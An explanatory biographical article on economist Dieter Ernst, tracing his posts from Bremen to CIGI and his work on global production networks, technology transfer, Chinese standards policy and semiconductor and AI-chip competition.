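# Dieter Ernst, economist of global production networks and analyst of Chinese technology policy

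## Who is Dieter Ernst, and where has he worked?

Dieter Ernst is an economist who studies the electronics and semiconductor industries, especially how they spread across borders and how firms in poorer countries learn from the large companies they supply. He has worked at universities and research institutes in Europe and the United States, longest at the East-West Center in Honolulu. He later became a senior fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Canada. Much of his writing since about 2010 deals with China and its policies on innovation, technical standards and chips.

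His work matters to debates on AI because advanced AI runs on specialised chips. China long bought its best ones from abroad, and the US government has restricted the supply. People disagree about whether this will hold China back or push it to build its own industry. Ernst was working on a similar question in 1981, when he wrote about technological dominance and dependence in semiconductor manufacturing. In 2020 he examined the problem from the Chinese side in a report of about 70 pages on China's AI chips. A notice carried by Design & Reuse, a trade site for chip designers, presented the report as a challenge to the common American belief that China was building a lead in AI. The debate continued in September 2026, when Wessner (2026) argued in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American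 lead.

A few terms recur in his work. A global production network is a cross-border network of suppliers, subsidiaries and partners that a large firm coordinates to make its products. Ernst calls this firm the "flagship". Chip design means laying out a chip's circuits with specialised software, and fabrication means manufacturing the chip. Different companies often do the two jobs, in different countries. Ernst (2020) wrote that, until recently, foreign chips powered Chinese companies' AI applications, and that most came from a small group of US designers and from factories in Taiwan.

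An AI chip is a semiconductor designed for training or running AI models. An export control is a government rule that bans, or requires a licence for, the sale or transfer of goods, software or knowledge abroad. Ernst pointed out that US officials can treat passing information to a foreign national as an export that needs a licence. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence. By 2020 it included Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and China's leading AI start-ups.

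### Germany and The Hague

Ernst holds a doctorate in economics from the University of Bremen, according to *Dr. Dieter Ernst*, a 2011 biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that doesn't give the year of the degree. *Dieter Ernst*, an unofficial profile on The Org, also lists a master's degree in development economics from the Freie Universität Berlin.

Before he published on chips, Ernst and three co-authors wrote a 1975 article in the *Journal of Peace Research* on militarisation and arms production in "peripheral countries". It is the earliest entry in his publication list on RePEc, a public index of economics research.

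By 1981 Ernst was working on a technology transfer project at the University of Hamburg. He was also a consultant to the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which promotes industry in developing countries. For UNIDO he wrote *Restructuring World Industry in a Period of Crisis* (Ernst 1981), a study of the semiconductor industry with more than 300 pages of main text. The study was part of a UNIDO research programme on how industry was moving between richer and poorer countries. He wrote it as an outside author, and his stated affiliation remained Hamburg.

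In 1985 the Institute of Social Studies in The Hague published his working paper on automation and employment in the electronics industries of the Third World. An article on the same theme appeared that March in the journal *World Development*. His biographies from 2001 to 2012 list no post at the institute, so it is unclear what else he did there.

### Paris, Berkeley and Copenhagen

Ernst then became a senior adviser at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris, whose members are mostly rich market economies. He next went to the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy (BRIE), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how technology and industrial organisation affect competition between countries. After that, he became a professor at Copenhagen Business School.

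The official biographies give this sequence without dates. The only dates come from The Org, which lists Ernst at the OECD from 1986 to 1992, at BRIE from 1992 to 1996, and at the East-West Center from 1999. The profile may not be fully reliable, since it still lists him as a current member of a committee that published its report in 2012. But its dates are probably about right, because they fit his publications. RePEc lists his first papers in the BRIE series in 1994, seven papers between 1997 and 1999 in the series of DRUID, a research network that Copenhagen Business School ran with Aalborg University, and his first Honolulu papers in 2000. His time in Copenhagen falls in the gap between 1996 and 1999.

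His title at Berkeley is less certain. The author notes in two East-West Center working papers, Ernst (2001) and Ernst (2002), list him as a former senior fellow. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2011 biography and the National Research Council's *Committee Member Biographies* (2012) list him as a former research director of BRIE. The older notes are also unclear because a semicolon separates the Roundtable from the university, and "senior fellow" follows the university. He may have held both titles, together or in turn. Every later biography uses "research director", but these biographies are so similar that they probably derive from one text, so their agreement is weak evidence.

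A smaller difference is that his Copenhagen professorship is in "international management" in the earlier notes and "international business" in the later ones. These are most likely two names for the same chair.

### Honolulu and Oslo

By July 2001 Ernst was a senior fellow and "theme leader" for economic studies at the East-West Center, which the US Congress established in 1960 to foster understanding and cooperation between the United States and the countries of Asia and the Pacific. The US government funds the Center, with further support from private agencies, individuals, corporations and governments in the region. Ernst wrote or co-wrote eight of the first ten papers in the Center's economics working paper series. His best-known ideas on global production networks date from these years.

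At the same time, he held a research professorship at the University of Oslo's Center for Technology and Innovation (TIK). The 2001 and 2002 notes list the post, but the biographies of 2011 and 2012 omit it, even from their lists of earlier positions. Its exact dates are unknown. Ernst wrote a 2002 paper with Jan Fagerberg and Jarle Hildrum on whether networks and information systems make knowledge less tied to place, and a version also appeared in Oslo's series. The three published together again in 2010 and 2011.

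The Center's funding is relevant to Ernst's later work, though it seems to have done little to soften his views. In June 2020 he criticised the US government's technology restrictions in the Center's own news and commentary service. The Center's working papers also carry a notice that the views are the author's and not necessarily the Center's.

### Adviser, committee member, witness

Alongside these posts Ernst did a good deal of advisory work, but his biographies don't clearly distinguish between sitting on a committee, advising an institution and speaking at a hearing. A witness at a hearing gives his own opinion and doesn't share responsibility for a result, as a committee member does.

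In 2001 Ernst was serving on a US Social Science Research Council committee on information technology and international cooperation. The council is a private non-profit body that supports social research. By 2011 he had also co-chaired one of its advisory committees, set up to develop a programme on innovation, business institutions and governance in Asia.

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, put him on their Committee on Global Approaches to Advanced Computing. According to the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012), a Defense Department office wanted to know how the rest of the world was responding to slower growth in processor performance, and the department paid for the committee's study. Performance had grown about a hundredfold per decade before 2004, but was forecast to only double per decade after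 that.

Six of the committee's nine members came from computing, including people from Intel, NVIDIA and Microsoft. The other three were Cong Cao, a sociologist of Chinese science, Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist in China's defence industry, and Ernst. They met in August, September and October 2011. Their 2012 report was an assessment without formal recommendations, so Ernst's membership does not tie him to any particular policy advice.

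Much less is known about Ernst's work for international organisations. He was a "scientific advisor" to the World Bank, the OECD, UNIDO and the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which deals with trade and investment in poorer countries. In 2002 he had the same role at the UN University's Institute for New Technologies in Maastricht and at the Japan Foundation's Globalization Project. The title could cover anything from a standing appointment to a single commissioned paper, and no biography says how long the work lasted or what it covered. One such job produced the 1981 UNIDO study.

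The biographies disagree most about Ernst's testimony. The National Research Council's 2012 biography describes him as an "advisor" to the National Science Foundation, the Social Science Research Council, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission and the Council on Foreign Relations, among others. *Dieter Ernst*, a speaker's biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, lists all four as bodies to which he "provided testimony", along with the National Academy of Sciences, the White House science office and the US-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue.

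Neither "testimony" nor "advisor" describes Ernst's role in every case. He testified in 2011 to the Review Commission, which Congress created to report on the security side of trade with China, so "testimony" is correct there and "advisor" overstates his role. The Council on Foreign Relations is a private membership organisation, so "testimony" there can hardly mean more than a talk or a briefing. "Testimony" understates his role at the Social Science Research Council, where he sat on committees. His link with ITIF itself seems to have been a single presentation, in December 2012, on China's innovation policy and its semiconductor industry.

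### CIGI and the latest known affiliation

According to its profile, *Centre for International Governance Innovation*, CIGI is an independent, non-partisan think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, that was founded in 2001 and works on international governance. The governments of Canada and Ontario and CIGI's founder, the businessman Jim Balsillie, fund it, according to the credits of CIGI's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025).

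It is not clear when Ernst joined CIGI, but he was a senior fellow there by July 2017, the date of *China's Standard-Essential Patents Challenge* (Ernst 2017), which is about patents that a company must license in order to follow a technical standard. He also kept his Honolulu affiliation. The abstract page for *Competing in Artificial Intelligence Chips* (Ernst 2020), which CIGI published in spring 2020, lists both. He did the fieldwork for that report in 2019 in cooperation with Tsinghua University in Beijing. In April 2020 he also wrote a newspaper commentary on the AI chip race. His South China Morning Post author page, *Dieter Ernst*, gives only the CIGI title.

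The latest confirmed record of his posts is from 16 June 2020, when he was a senior fellow at CIGI and an adjunct senior fellow at the East-West Center. He had previously held a full fellowship at the East-West Center, and "adjunct" usually means a looser attachment. It is unclear when the change took place.

He went on writing for CIGI for at least another year. *Supply Chain Regulation in the Service of Geopolitics*, his last known publication, is a 40-page paper on semiconductors that draws on interviews with industry experts from April 2021. He must have finished it in June 2021 or later, because it quotes US senator Chuck Schumer speaking just before the Senate passed a bill on competition with China that month. Online profiles that still place him in Honolulu are poor evidence of where he is now. The RePEc page gives the East-West Center as his only affiliation, but its list of his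 work ends in 2011. Whether he still held either fellowship in late 2026 is unknown.

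## How did he explain the spread of technology through global production networks?

Ernst first studied technology as a source of power over poorer countries, and later studied how firms in those countries learn from the foreign companies they supply. In both periods he wanted to know who can use, change and improve a technology once a foreign company has brought it into a country.

### Arms production and dependence

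His first work on the subject was about weapons. *Militarization, Arms Transfer and Arms Production in Peripheral Countries* (Albrecht, Ernst and colleagues, 1975) discussed the "periphery", the poorer countries that had entered the world economy on the richer countries' terms. *Armamentos y subdesarrollo*, a Spanish essay by the same four authors, argued that force had opened these countries to the world market and kept them in it.

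They also thought that a poorer country could not free itself by making its own weapons. India and Argentina had both started to build combat aircraft and then suspended the programmes. Complex weapons still needed foreign parts, special materials and technical skill. In India, making arms at home cost more foreign currency than importing them. Arms companies were also beginning to divide their work into small pieces, some simple enough for unskilled workers in low-wage countries, so a country could gain an assembly line without learning to design what it made.

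Japan was Albrecht and colleagues' main example of a country that had done better. It had heavily restricted foreign investment during its early industrialisation, so foreign companies sold it even their most advanced technology on commercial terms. The authors doubted that any poorer country of the 1970s had enough bargaining power to do the same.

In 1980 Ernst edited *The New International Division of Labour, Technology and Underdevelopment*. In its opening chapter he called technology "a major instrument of domination". In his view, social and political change drove history, rather than machines by themselves, but control over technology had become an important form of power, especially for rich countries over poor ones.

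The chapter counts a technology as transferred only if the receiving country can use it, adapt it, reproduce it and develop it further for its own needs. By this definition, Ernst thought, most of the technology that flowed to poorer countries was never transferred. He called a country technologically dependent if it had to import both technology and the ability to use it, and could not adapt or improve the technology on its own.

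Exporting technology on these terms let companies earn more from ageing products, enter markets that were closed to finished goods, and make others share the cost of research. That cost was rising fast. Creating one research job in West German industry cost 140,000 marks in 1970 and nearly 220,000 in 1977. When a company set up its own subsidiary abroad, the knowledge stayed inside the company, and the host government could do little about it. Governments could do somewhat more when technology came through licences or contracts for complete plants.

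Even a country with its own steel or machine-tool plants might gain little, because a multinational could give up formal control of a plant and still dominate the research, engineering, finance and logistics the plant relied on. Ernst called this "cumulative hierarchical control". It is the closest thing in his early work to the later idea of the flagship, which also controls companies it doesn't own.

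His remedy was greater self-reliance. He wanted poorer countries to import selectively, giving priority to the technology needed to make machinery for basic needs, and to build up their own engineering and research. They could also pool engineers and share information. But he was sceptical of the official efforts to arrange this. A 1978 UN conference in Buenos Aires had adopted a plan for such cooperation without setting aside special funds, and had left control with the UN Development Programme, where by his account the main donors had the most say.

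This account left poorer countries with few good options, because a new factory could deepen their dependence as easily as reduce it. It also fits badly with what happened in East Asia. In 1980 Ernst mentioned South Korean firms as technology suppliers, but mainly as subcontractors in other companies' deals. By 2002 he was listing South Korea among the specialised centres that supplied the world's computer makers with memory chips and displays.

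### The 1981 study of chips

In a 1981 study for UNIDO, Ernst applied his questions to a single industry. Among other things, he challenged the theory of the "new international division of labour", according to which manufacturers had learned to split production into simple steps and were moving those steps to countries where labour was cheap. Chip assembly, in which workers mount finished chips in protective packages, looked like a perfect example.

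Ernst argued that innovation affects industry differently in an economic crisis than it did in the long boom that ended in the early 1970s, because companies develop different technologies and introduce them at a different speed. He also argued that a crisis changes how far governments and companies can compromise and how hard they fight. In his view, technology influences where factories go, but economic, social and political power matters more. He thought that most predictions about industry moving from rich countries to poor ones needed considerable revision.

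Ernst found that output and exports were still rising in all the major locations for offshore chip assembly, but investment was slowing and employment was stagnating or falling. The value these locations added to the product had risen and then declined. A country could therefore export more chips without gaining jobs, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which cheap labour keeps attracting work.

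Ernst also criticised the opposite forecast, made by some writers, that automation would bring industries such as clothing and television manufacture back to rich countries. He saw conflicting signs in chip assembly. There was a case for automating the work and bringing it home, but the German company Siemens was making a renewed push abroad. His alternative began with how companies reorganise work and save on machinery and materials as well as wages.

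The study also discussed "silicon foundry services", or making chips for outside designers, which he also covered in his later account of Taiwan. He returned to the chip industry in a 1983 book, *The Global Race in Microelectronics*.

### The turn to Asian firms

In the 1990s Ernst turned from the countries that technology seemed to pass by to those whose firms had begun to compete. Ernst and O'Connor (1992) studied the newly industrialising economies in *Competing in the Electronics Industry*. Judging by the titles in RePEc's list, he then wrote about the Asian networks of Japanese electronics firms (1994 and 1997), Taiwan (1995 and 1998), and South Korea (1998). The Korean paper was about technological learning, and the 1998 paper on Taiwan was about what allows small firms to compete in high-tech industries.

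These studies suggested that foreign companies differ in how they behave. By 2002 Ernst considered it well established that networks vary with the flagship's nationality, its home country's institutions and the products it makes. These differences affect a local supplier's incentive to invest in new skills, so a government can benefit from choosing carefully among foreign companies.

In *From Partial to Systemic Globalization*, a report for a research project on data storage, Ernst (1997) examined the electronics industry's international networks. He later cited it for two points that became part of his general theory. The first is that flagships differ widely in what they hand over to suppliers. The second is that they build networks for market power as well as efficiency, because a network can protect a near-monopoly and make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

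### How a network passes on knowledge

Ernst developed the mature theory with Linsu Kim, a management scholar at Korea University in Seoul. *Global Production Networks, Knowledge Diffusion, and Local Capability Formation* first presented it as a working paper in 2001, and *Research Policy* published a version in December 2002. Ernst also set out the reasoning at length in his own paper in May 2002, where he used the term "global flagship networks".

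Ernst's theory starts with why a large company needs a network. Until the early 1980s IBM did almost everything itself, from chips and computers to software and sales. Then trade and investment became freer, and communication became cheaper. Companies now had to sell at a low price, offer something different from their rivals, and reach the market at the right moment. Ernst argued that no company, however dominant, could develop all the abilities this required on its own. Large companies therefore kept the work in which they had a strategic advantage and bought the rest from specialists. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, relied on 32 manufacturing plants around the world that were formally independent but had to pass a long certification process.

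Economists often explain such choices by comparing the costs of dealing with outside suppliers with the costs of doing the work in-house. Ernst accepted that these costs matter but thought this explanation left out too much. He drew on the business historian Alfred Chandler, who had found that large companies grew mainly by pursuing profit and market power through higher output and faster coordination.

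The flagship has to teach new suppliers how to meet its technical specifications. It also had to share important design information early and have its suppliers' engineers regularly take part in the design work, because some electronics products stayed on the market for six months or less and overseas factories often had to start making them soon after launch.

At first this knowledge consists of routine procedures for manufacturing and services. As the supplier improves, the flagship has a reason to hand over harder tasks, such as adapting a production process, managing deliveries from other suppliers or developing part of a product. These tasks require more knowledge, which the supplier can use to improve again. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together and can't easily write it down. For this reason Ernst thought that licences and foreign investment,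 the channels economists usually studied, were only a small, visible part of how knowledge spreads. Suppliers also learn by helping with prototypes, hearing what customers want and talking informally with engineers in other countries. The internet makes such exchanges easier at a distance, but he thought this was true only for people who already knew each other from talking in person.

None of this guarantees that the supplier learns. Ernst used the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use outside knowledge, which the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal had introduced in 1990. He included in it a supplier's resources, existing skills and motivation. Flagships pressured suppliers by threatening to drop them. They checked a supplier's finances, scored its performance every quarter, and expected a price and delivery date within hours of a request.

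Pressure alone is not enough, because learning costs money and may not pay off. A supplier will invest if the flagship commits for a reasonably long time and provides a stable income and better information about markets and technology than the supplier could get elsewhere. Ernst admitted that many networks might not offer all this. He also thought most governments were too weak to make flagships offer it, except those of very large economies such as China, India and Brazil. Smaller countries had to help their own suppliers instead, through training, support services and incentives to invest.

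### Why the gains stay concentrated

Many economists at the time believed that advanced knowledge stays in a few places, because people exchange ideas best when they work near each other. Ernst wanted to amend this view without throwing it out. Knowledge was reaching new regions, he argued, but only a limited number of specialised clusters, and the harder a product was to make, the fewer places made it. His examples from the computer industry around 2002 show the pattern:

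| Product or stage | Where flagships obtained it |
|---|---|
| Final assembly of personal computers | Major growth markets in the US, Europe and Asia |
| Keyboards, mice and power supplies | Many sources in Asia, Mexico and Europe's periphery |
| Memory chips and displays | Mainly Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore |
| Hard disk drives | A group of locations in Southeast Asia centred on Singapore |
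| Microprocessors | A few Intel affiliates, two other American suppliers and Via Technologies of Taiwan |

Gains are uneven within a cluster as well. Higher-tier suppliers deal directly with flagships, own valuable technology and can afford to keep learning. Lower-tier suppliers mostly work for the higher-tier ones. They compete on low cost, speed and flexibility, have weak finances, and can lose their orders at short notice. Ernst called them "price breakers" and "capacity buffers" because larger firms use them to push prices down and to cover peaks in demand.

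### Taiwan's small computer firms

Taiwan is the clearest example of this process. Taiwanese firms often coordinated the supply of keyboards, mice and other standard parts for computer companies. To do this well, a firm had to learn the flagship's specifications and procedures. If it proved reliable, it could take on more of the work between the flagship and the final product, which required knowing more about the flagship's plans and customers.

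Ernst used the Acer group as his example of a higher-tier supplier. It stood between the global flagships and Taiwan's smaller suppliers, so the smaller firms learned much of what they knew indirectly. Some higher-tier suppliers had built small international networks of their own. Ernst listed Taiwan both among the clusters that competed on cost and speed and among the specialised centres, in its case for memory chips and displays. By 2002 Taiwan also had foundries that manufactured chips for designers in Silicon Valley.

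The case fits Ernst's theory well, but the flagships may not have been the only cause. He named Taiwan, along with Denmark and Singapore, as a place where public policy had promoted local suppliers, and informal ties between engineers in different countries may also have helped. We can't tell from this case how far Taiwanese firms would have got with the flagships' knowledge but no help from their government, or with that help but less contact with flagships.

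### How well does the theory hold up?

Malaysia is a harder case than Taiwan. Ernst wrote a paper on its upgrading prospects in 2002, and in the title of a 2003 paper he asked how sustainable the benefits of global production networks were. He had classed Malaysia among the places that offered flagships lower costs and quick delivery. Such a country can lose work to a cheaper one unless its own firms move on to more difficult tasks. Under the theory, lasting success depends on whether local suppliers have the money, skills and motivation to absorb what the flagships know, so high electronics exports are poor evidence of it. The 1981 figures on chip assembly, which showed exports rising but not jobs, had already given a reason for caution.

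In *Limits to Modularity* (2005), Ernst used evidence from chip design to argue against the view that modular products make coordination between companies easy. The parts of a modular product fit together through standard connections, as most parts of a personal computer do, so in theory each company can design its own part while knowing little about the others. If this were generally true, flagships would have little reason to teach their suppliers, and Ernst's explanation of how technology spreads would be much weaker.

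Ernst had already made part of the argument in his 2002 paper. He pointed out that Californian chip designers and Taiwanese foundries had to exchange a great deal of demanding technical knowledge, even though their work looked cleanly divided and some firms traded ready-made pieces of chip designs. Modularity was still real, and by his own account standard components had helped break up the old integrated computer industry. His objection is therefore strongest for complex chips and much weaker for keyboards or power supplies.

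The American sociologist Gary Gereffi and others developed a rival approach, which follows a product through the chain of stages in which it is made and sold in different countries. Ernst considered it largely complementary to his own. But it focuses mainly on who earns the "rents", meaning profits above what a competitive market would normally allow, and his theory explains much less about that. A supplier can learn a great deal from a flagship and still earn very little, because the flagship uses its power to push down the price it pays.

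Ernst replied that nobody had found a convincing way to measure how rents are divided between countries. Multinationals can shift profits through the prices their branches charge each other. He gave Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an example of how well companies could hide their finances. He thought that a focus on knowledge raised fewer problems with data.

That is only a partial answer. Tacit knowledge is hardly easier to measure than profit, and his evidence in the 2002 paper is mostly examples from electronics. His theory also depends on how profits are shared, since he held that suppliers need a stable income to pay for learning. If the flagship keeps most of the gains, its suppliers may know what they need to learn but be unable to pay for it.

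## How did he come to work on Chinese technology policy?

Ernst came to Chinese policy through chip design. By the mid-2000s he had seen that design and engineering were following the factories to Asia, which he called "innovation offshoring". The East-West Center's list of his publications includes a 2005 article on why chip design was moving to Asia and a 2007 piece on how China's information technology industry could get beyond the "global factory" model. In 2011 he published three pieces on China's innovation policy, in addition to his testimony to Congress's China commission.

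### Research follows the factories

Ernst (2009), in *A New Geography of Knowledge in the Electronics Industry?*, argued that electronics companies now ran global innovation networks, which extend a production network from manufacturing to design, engineering and research. Studies of patents around 1990 had suggested that large companies moved research abroad less than almost anything else they did. This fitted the common view that people share tacit knowledge best when they work near each other, but Ernst argued that electronics companies had since found ways around the need to be close.

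He explained part of the pressure with a formula that chip companies typically used:

return on investment = sales volume × (price − manufacturing cost) ÷ development cost

Companies had already used automation to cut manufacturing costs. To raise returns much further, they had to make development cheaper, and a chip designer in Asia typically cost 10 to 30 percent as much as one in Silicon Valley.

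Ernst thought demand mattered just as much. Companies needed engineers near Asia's many factories and wanted to be close to customers in China's growing market. Ageing workforces were making engineers scarcer in rich countries. Cheaper communication and freer trade, which had helped to spread manufacturing, now also made it practical to split a research project between distant teams. Some Silicon Valley start-ups could raise venture capital only if they promised to develop products in Asia.

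Ernst drew his evidence from a database of almost 150 companies, which he built from questionnaires and case studies. He used it to study the work of global brands, specialised suppliers and small start-ups in China, Taiwan, South Korea and India. The OECD had concluded in 2008 that global research networks were still few and mostly belonged to big firms. Ernst replied that the official data were years out of date and too coarse to show what was happening. His database is good evidence of how the networks worked, but he had picked the companies for variety and most of his information was qualitative, so it doesn't reliably show how common the networks were. A 2005 UN survey that he cited is more useful on that point. By 2004 China was the third most important location for companies' overseas research, after the US and Britain, and 67 percent of the companies surveyed expected to do a larger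 share of their research abroad.

Companies could move research to Asia while keeping control of it elsewhere. Intel's laboratory in Bangalore had about 3,000 staff, and in 2008 it claimed its first "complete" design of a processor, the Xeon 7400. Ernst found that Intel had developed the basic architecture entirely in the US. The Indian engineers had mostly rechecked the design, laid out the chip and tested whether a factory could make it. He saw this as real progress in skills, but the division of labour was still very unequal. He ranked the world's research locations in four tiers, with centres in the US, Japan and Europe at the top, then Taiwan and South Korea, then the big Chinese and Indian hubs, and finally smaller, cheaper cities such as Chengdu.

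Ernst kept much of the earlier network theory in this account. Flagships still set the direction, and suppliers still learned because the flagship needed them to improve. But flagships no longer came only from rich countries. China Mobile led a handset network with eight layers of suppliers, and Huawei had research centres in Texas, Stockholm, Moscow and Bangalore, near the companies it wanted to learn from. Learning from the flagship had been enough to make Asian firms fast followers, but Ernst now thought they would gain less and less from a network unless they did more research of their own.

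### Could Chinese firms learn to innovate in foreign networks?

Ernst asked this question in the title of a 2008 book chapter, *Can Chinese IT Firms Develop Innovative Capabilities within Global Knowledge Networks?* In the 2009 study he concluded that Asian firms in general could develop such capabilities if they invested in research and their governments helped, but that this would not happen automatically.

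He took seriously the fear that networks might be a "poisoned chalice". Foreign laboratories compete with local firms for a small pool of experienced engineers and push up their pay. These laboratories often have little interest in sharing knowledge and may learn more from local firms than they teach them. The Taiwanese economist Tain-jy Chen had added that companies in advanced countries could use patents to shut latecomers out of the most profitable new industries. Ernst acknowledged these risks but thought the balance was moving towards sharing, because flagships needed outside ideas and could keep good engineers in Asia only by giving them interesting work.

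His advice depended on what kind of innovation a firm attempted. He adapted a scheme by the management scholars Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark:

| Type | What changes | Ernst's example | Prospects for Asian latecomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Small improvements to an existing design | Dell's direct sales | Good |
| Modular | New components in an existing design | Samsung's memory chips | Only a few firms |
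| Architectural | Known components combined in a new way | Apple's iPod | Good, for firms that know their market |
| Radical | Both components and design | The microprocessor | Poor without heavy state support |

Architectural innovation suited Chinese firms because they knew what Chinese customers wanted and could buy the components from specialists. In 2005, Huawei combined existing technologies in one piece of network equipment that did the work of several, and aimed it at telecoms operators that needed to save money. Radical projects were harder. China had decided to build its own supercomputers in response to export controls, and one of them ranked tenth in the world in 2004. Ernst called such results impressive but costly, and thought the market for them was probably small.

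Ernst wrote that a firm must do basic research in-house to absorb outside knowledge well, yet he recommended architectural innovation partly because it needs much less science. A firm that followed this recommendation might do well for years and still lack the research base to go further.

### Why China wanted its own standards

A compatibility standard is a set of specifications that lets products from different companies work together, such as a phone and a mobile network. The number of "essential" patents, which a company must license to follow a standard, had grown quickly. Companies claimed 140 for GSM, the European second-generation mobile standard, and more than 6,000 individual patents protected W-CDMA, one of the third-generation standards. Companies that own essential patents can trade licences with each other, but a newcomer has none to trade and must pay for its licences.

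China's answer was part of "indigenous innovation", its policy of developing and owning more of the technology it uses. Ernst published a 122-page study of the standards side of this policy in June 2011. The US Defense Department's Minerva programme funded the wider project. That August he summed up the argument in *Toward Greater Pragmatism?* (Ernst 2011), where he listed what China hoped to gain, including lower licence fees, a platform for its own inventions and eventually a say in international standards. China also wanted protection from foreign products. Its standards agency had written in 2004 that standards could serve as barriers against them, now that membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had limited the use of tariffs and quotas.

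Ernst saw some sense in the plan, because a government that mandates one standard can create a national market quickly, and China could mobilise a lot of money for it. But he thought the system was badly fragmented. Ministries fought over jurisdiction, key terms were vague, and private firms had little influence. Officials also drew up lists of approved products, which soon went out of date and rewarded existing technology over new inventions. He especially worried about China's rules for certifying information security, which he expected to hamper its own innovators and cause trade disputes.

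He also doubted the common American expectation that China would end up with a voluntary, market-led system like the one in the US. Even Chinese reformers wanted the government to keep coordinating standards and innovation policy.

Ernst kept working on the subject, which seems to have helped bring him to CIGI. In November 2016 he presented a paper in Changsha on what essential patents mean for emerging economies. The East-West Center was then planning workshops with CIGI, starting in 2017, on how patent rules should change as companies spread their research across borders. CIGI published his paper on China's essential patents in July 2017.

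### The hearing of 15 June 2011

In *Testimony of Dr. Dieter Ernst*, Ernst (2011) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's innovation policy was no threat to American leadership in science and technology, but should be a "wake-up call". China's share of world research spending had risen from 9.1 percent in 2008 to 12.3 percent in 2010, but the US share was still 34.4 percent. China owned only two percent of the world's patents, and 95 percent of those were in force only in China. No Chinese company was among the top 20 research spenders in information technology. China had the world's fastest supercomputer, but it relied on Nvidia processors, which Chinese engineers had connected in a new way.

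These figures support his claim that China was behind, but a rise of three percentage points in two years is fast, so it might not have stayed behind for long. Some of the evidence was also old. He said the 15 companies with the best record on patent citations were all American, which seems to be the same figure he had dated to 2002 in his 2009 study.

Others at the hearing took a harsher view, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's transcript, *China’s Five-Year Plan, Indigenous Innovation and Technology Transfers and Outsourcing* (2011). Patrick Mulloy, who co-chaired the hearing, said that China made foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access or government contracts, although it had promised the WTO that it would end forced transfers. China maintained that these were the companies' own business decisions. Adam Segal of the Council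 on Foreign Relations also thought that China was using procurement rules, rival standards and weak patent protection to force transfers, but he was unsure how much this would help Chinese innovation.

Ernst didn't dispute that the policy caused trade conflicts, and he said the US had a right to safeguards against forced transfer. He disagreed about what would work. He saw groups with conflicting interests where outsiders saw a single plan from the top. Exporters and firms with many patents, such as Huawei and Lenovo, wanted China to follow international rules. Research institutes and firms that sold mainly at home wanted lower licence fees and less dependence on foreigners, while the security and military establishment wanted control over information networks. In his August brief he added the makers of unlicensed phones, who had at least 40 percent of the Chinese handset market and opposed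 stronger patent laws.

He had also found that Beijing tended to issue very demanding rules at first. After foreign companies and Chinese companies with their own patents objected, officials relaxed some requirements but left others ambiguous. Ernst thought American negotiators could use this pattern by building coalitions with the Chinese who wanted a more open system.

"I don't see the subtleties," Commissioner Michael Wessel told Ernst. He said China published its goals and usually reached them, and that when it dropped a written rule, it continued the practice. Ernst answered that the Chinese did mean what they said and wanted to catch up within 20 or 30 years, but that the subtleties were in their arguments over how to do it. He agreed that some very powerful factions wanted self-sufficiency and that the US also had to apply pressure. Ernst's evidence doesn't settle the matter, because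 we would also expect rules to stay ambiguous after a concession if Wessel was right.

Ernst's recommendations to the US were as much about America as about China:

- The government should monitor Chinese policy more closely, and companies should help pay for this and report the harm they suffered.
- Each side should give something. China should accept safeguards against forced transfer, and the US should take seriously China's complaints about limits on its investments, controls on exports with military uses, and the way patent licensing shares out the gains.
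- The US should spend more on basic research, improve science education, and find investors willing to wait for results. It should also strengthen partnerships between government and business, such as the Defense Department's research agency DARPA.
- It should keep manufacturing at home where it could, since engineering and research jobs tended to follow the factories abroad.

In August 2011 Ernst was cautiously optimistic that Chinese policy would become more pragmatic, though he saw signs of a harder line before the 2012 party congress. Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, said in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission on Foreign Investment* (2015) that China had rapidly stepped up indigenous innovation since Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and that it now used the "stick" against foreign producers as well as the "carrot" for its own. If Atkinson was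 right, Ernst had underestimated the factions he warned about.

### The chip puzzle

Atkinson also moderated Ernst's talk at ITIF on 13 December 2012. Ernst discussed why Chinese firms still had such a small role in making and designing chips despite massive government efforts, according to ITIF's *China's Indigenous Innovation Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2012). He set out the full argument in *Why Does China Still Play a Limited Role in Semiconductor Innovation?* (2013). The gap between the chips China used and those it produced had grown from $5.7 billion in 1999 to $100.5 billion in 2011. Foreign companies with Chinese plants bought most of these chips, so the gap partly reflected how much of the world's electronics was assembled in China.

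Ernst disagreed with the many trade economists who blamed state direction and protection. Citing Joseph Stiglitz and the former World Bank chief economist Justin Yifu Lin, he argued that government help can work if it fits a country's industry. He thought Beijing had given the wrong kind of help. It wanted to recreate as much of the chip industry as possible inside China, and to use foreign technology only as a step towards Chinese patents. Meanwhile, Chinese design firms were advancing by buying design software, renting foreign factories and hiring engineers who had worked in the US. The head of Spreadtrum, a successful design firm, told him that this let Chinese firms work around their weaknesses. Ernst wanted China to combine the two strategies, which so far had been largely unconnected.

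Ernst's view of how firms learn had changed. In his earlier theory, a supplier learned mostly from the flagship above it, but these firms chose their technology from many sources, and their main obstacle was often domestic. In *Trade and innovation in global networks* (2014), Ernst made a similar change in general terms. He proposed studying how regions and networks affect each other, whereas earlier work had looked only at how networks affect regions.

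China changed its approach in June 2014 with new guidelines for the chip industry and a national investment fund of 120 billion yuan, then about $19 billion. A year later, the "Made in China 2025" plan set a target of making 40 percent of the country's chips at home by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. According to Ernst's 2016 working paper *China's bold strategy for semiconductors*, domestic production covered less than 13 percent of demand.

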